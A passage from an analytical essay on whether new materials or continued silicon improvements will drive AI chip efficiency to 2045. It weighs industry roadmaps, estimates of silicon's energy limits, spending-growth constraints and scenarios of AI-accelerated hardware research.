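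Industry plans also rely mostly on improvements other than new materials. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. Its co-authors include researchers from NVIDIA, Google, IBM and OpenAI. For the next two to five years, it lists specialised accelerators, stacked memory, 3D packaging and better software. It places materials and transistors beyond conventional CMOS six to ten years away, and only "if manufacturable at scale".

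If chip efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, it would improve by a factor of only 13 in ten years, so reaching the 1,000-fold goal would require another factor of about 77 from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues identify low utilisation as one large source of waste, with deployed systems often operating at only 5–20% of their capacity. Raising utilisation from 10% to 40% would get four times as much work from the same chips, a far larger gain than a better wire could provide. The 1,000-fold goal also includes improvements in AI models, so it is not a forecast for hardware alone.

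### The case that new materials will be decisive

Other researchers think silicon is already close to its limits. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, put the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation and argue that further progress "will require fundamentally new devices and materials". They favour brain-inspired chips that store data in new kinds of memory and process it there.

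Katti and colleagues' minimum energy per operation looks too high. Current chips have already reached it, since Davidson and colleagues' figure of 10¹³ operations per joule equals 100 femtojoules per operation. Katti and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues, but Ho and colleagues' central estimate corresponds to about 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, about 30 times lower than 100 femtojoules. Katti and colleagues also think data centres are unlikely to use brain-like chips alongside GPUs soon, and expect the first uses in robots and sensors.

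An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, put the end of progress sooner. It used data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the improvement. Its model predicted that progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035 unless a fundamentally new technology appeared. But the prediction was for 32-bit performance, and AI chips have since gained much of their speed from using numbers with fewer bits and specialised circuits.

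If spending on AI chips kept growing 1.6-fold a year, it would exceed $20 trillion a year by 2035, which is most of the current output of the US economy, so spending growth must slow well before then. Once it does, better chips will have to provide a larger share of any further growth in computing power, and each hardware improvement will matter more than it does now.

If computation per watt doubles every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain over the H100 of 2022 would bring silicon to its limit in about 2043. Ho and colleagues' range of 40 to 1,000 times gives dates from 2036 to 2049. Epoch AI's chip overview also gives a growth rate of roughly 40% a year, which is faster than its doubling time implies and would bring the central date forward to 2038. Its comparison of two chips fits the slower rate better, because the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of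 2020, a gain of about 32% a year.

At the slower rate, silicon would still have room for another sevenfold improvement in 2035. If AI-run research doubled the pace from 2026, silicon would reach its limit by about 2034. New materials could then become decisive within ten years, because silicon would stop improving sooner and AI might also develop its replacement faster.

The order of events could still make new materials less important. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip technology, and chip production last. It estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude and chips by about 6. If software alone made AI progress accelerate very rapidly, the most important advances would happen on AI chips that already existed. New materials would matter later, and much more capable AI systems would be developing them by then.

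Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far ahead the forecast looks. A forecast to 2030 concerns silicon chips already in production or development, and with *h* at 0.1 the formula gives a topological conductor a chance of less than 2%. By 2035, a new material is still unlikely to affect the total much unless AI greatly speeds up hardware research. Extending the silicon trend to 2045 and later assumes either that the ceiling is higher than Ho and colleagues estimate or that something has replaced CMOS. The formula's probability for the topological conductor rises only to about 7% by 2045, so a long-range forecast of AI hardware should allow for new materials as a group without depending on any particular one.
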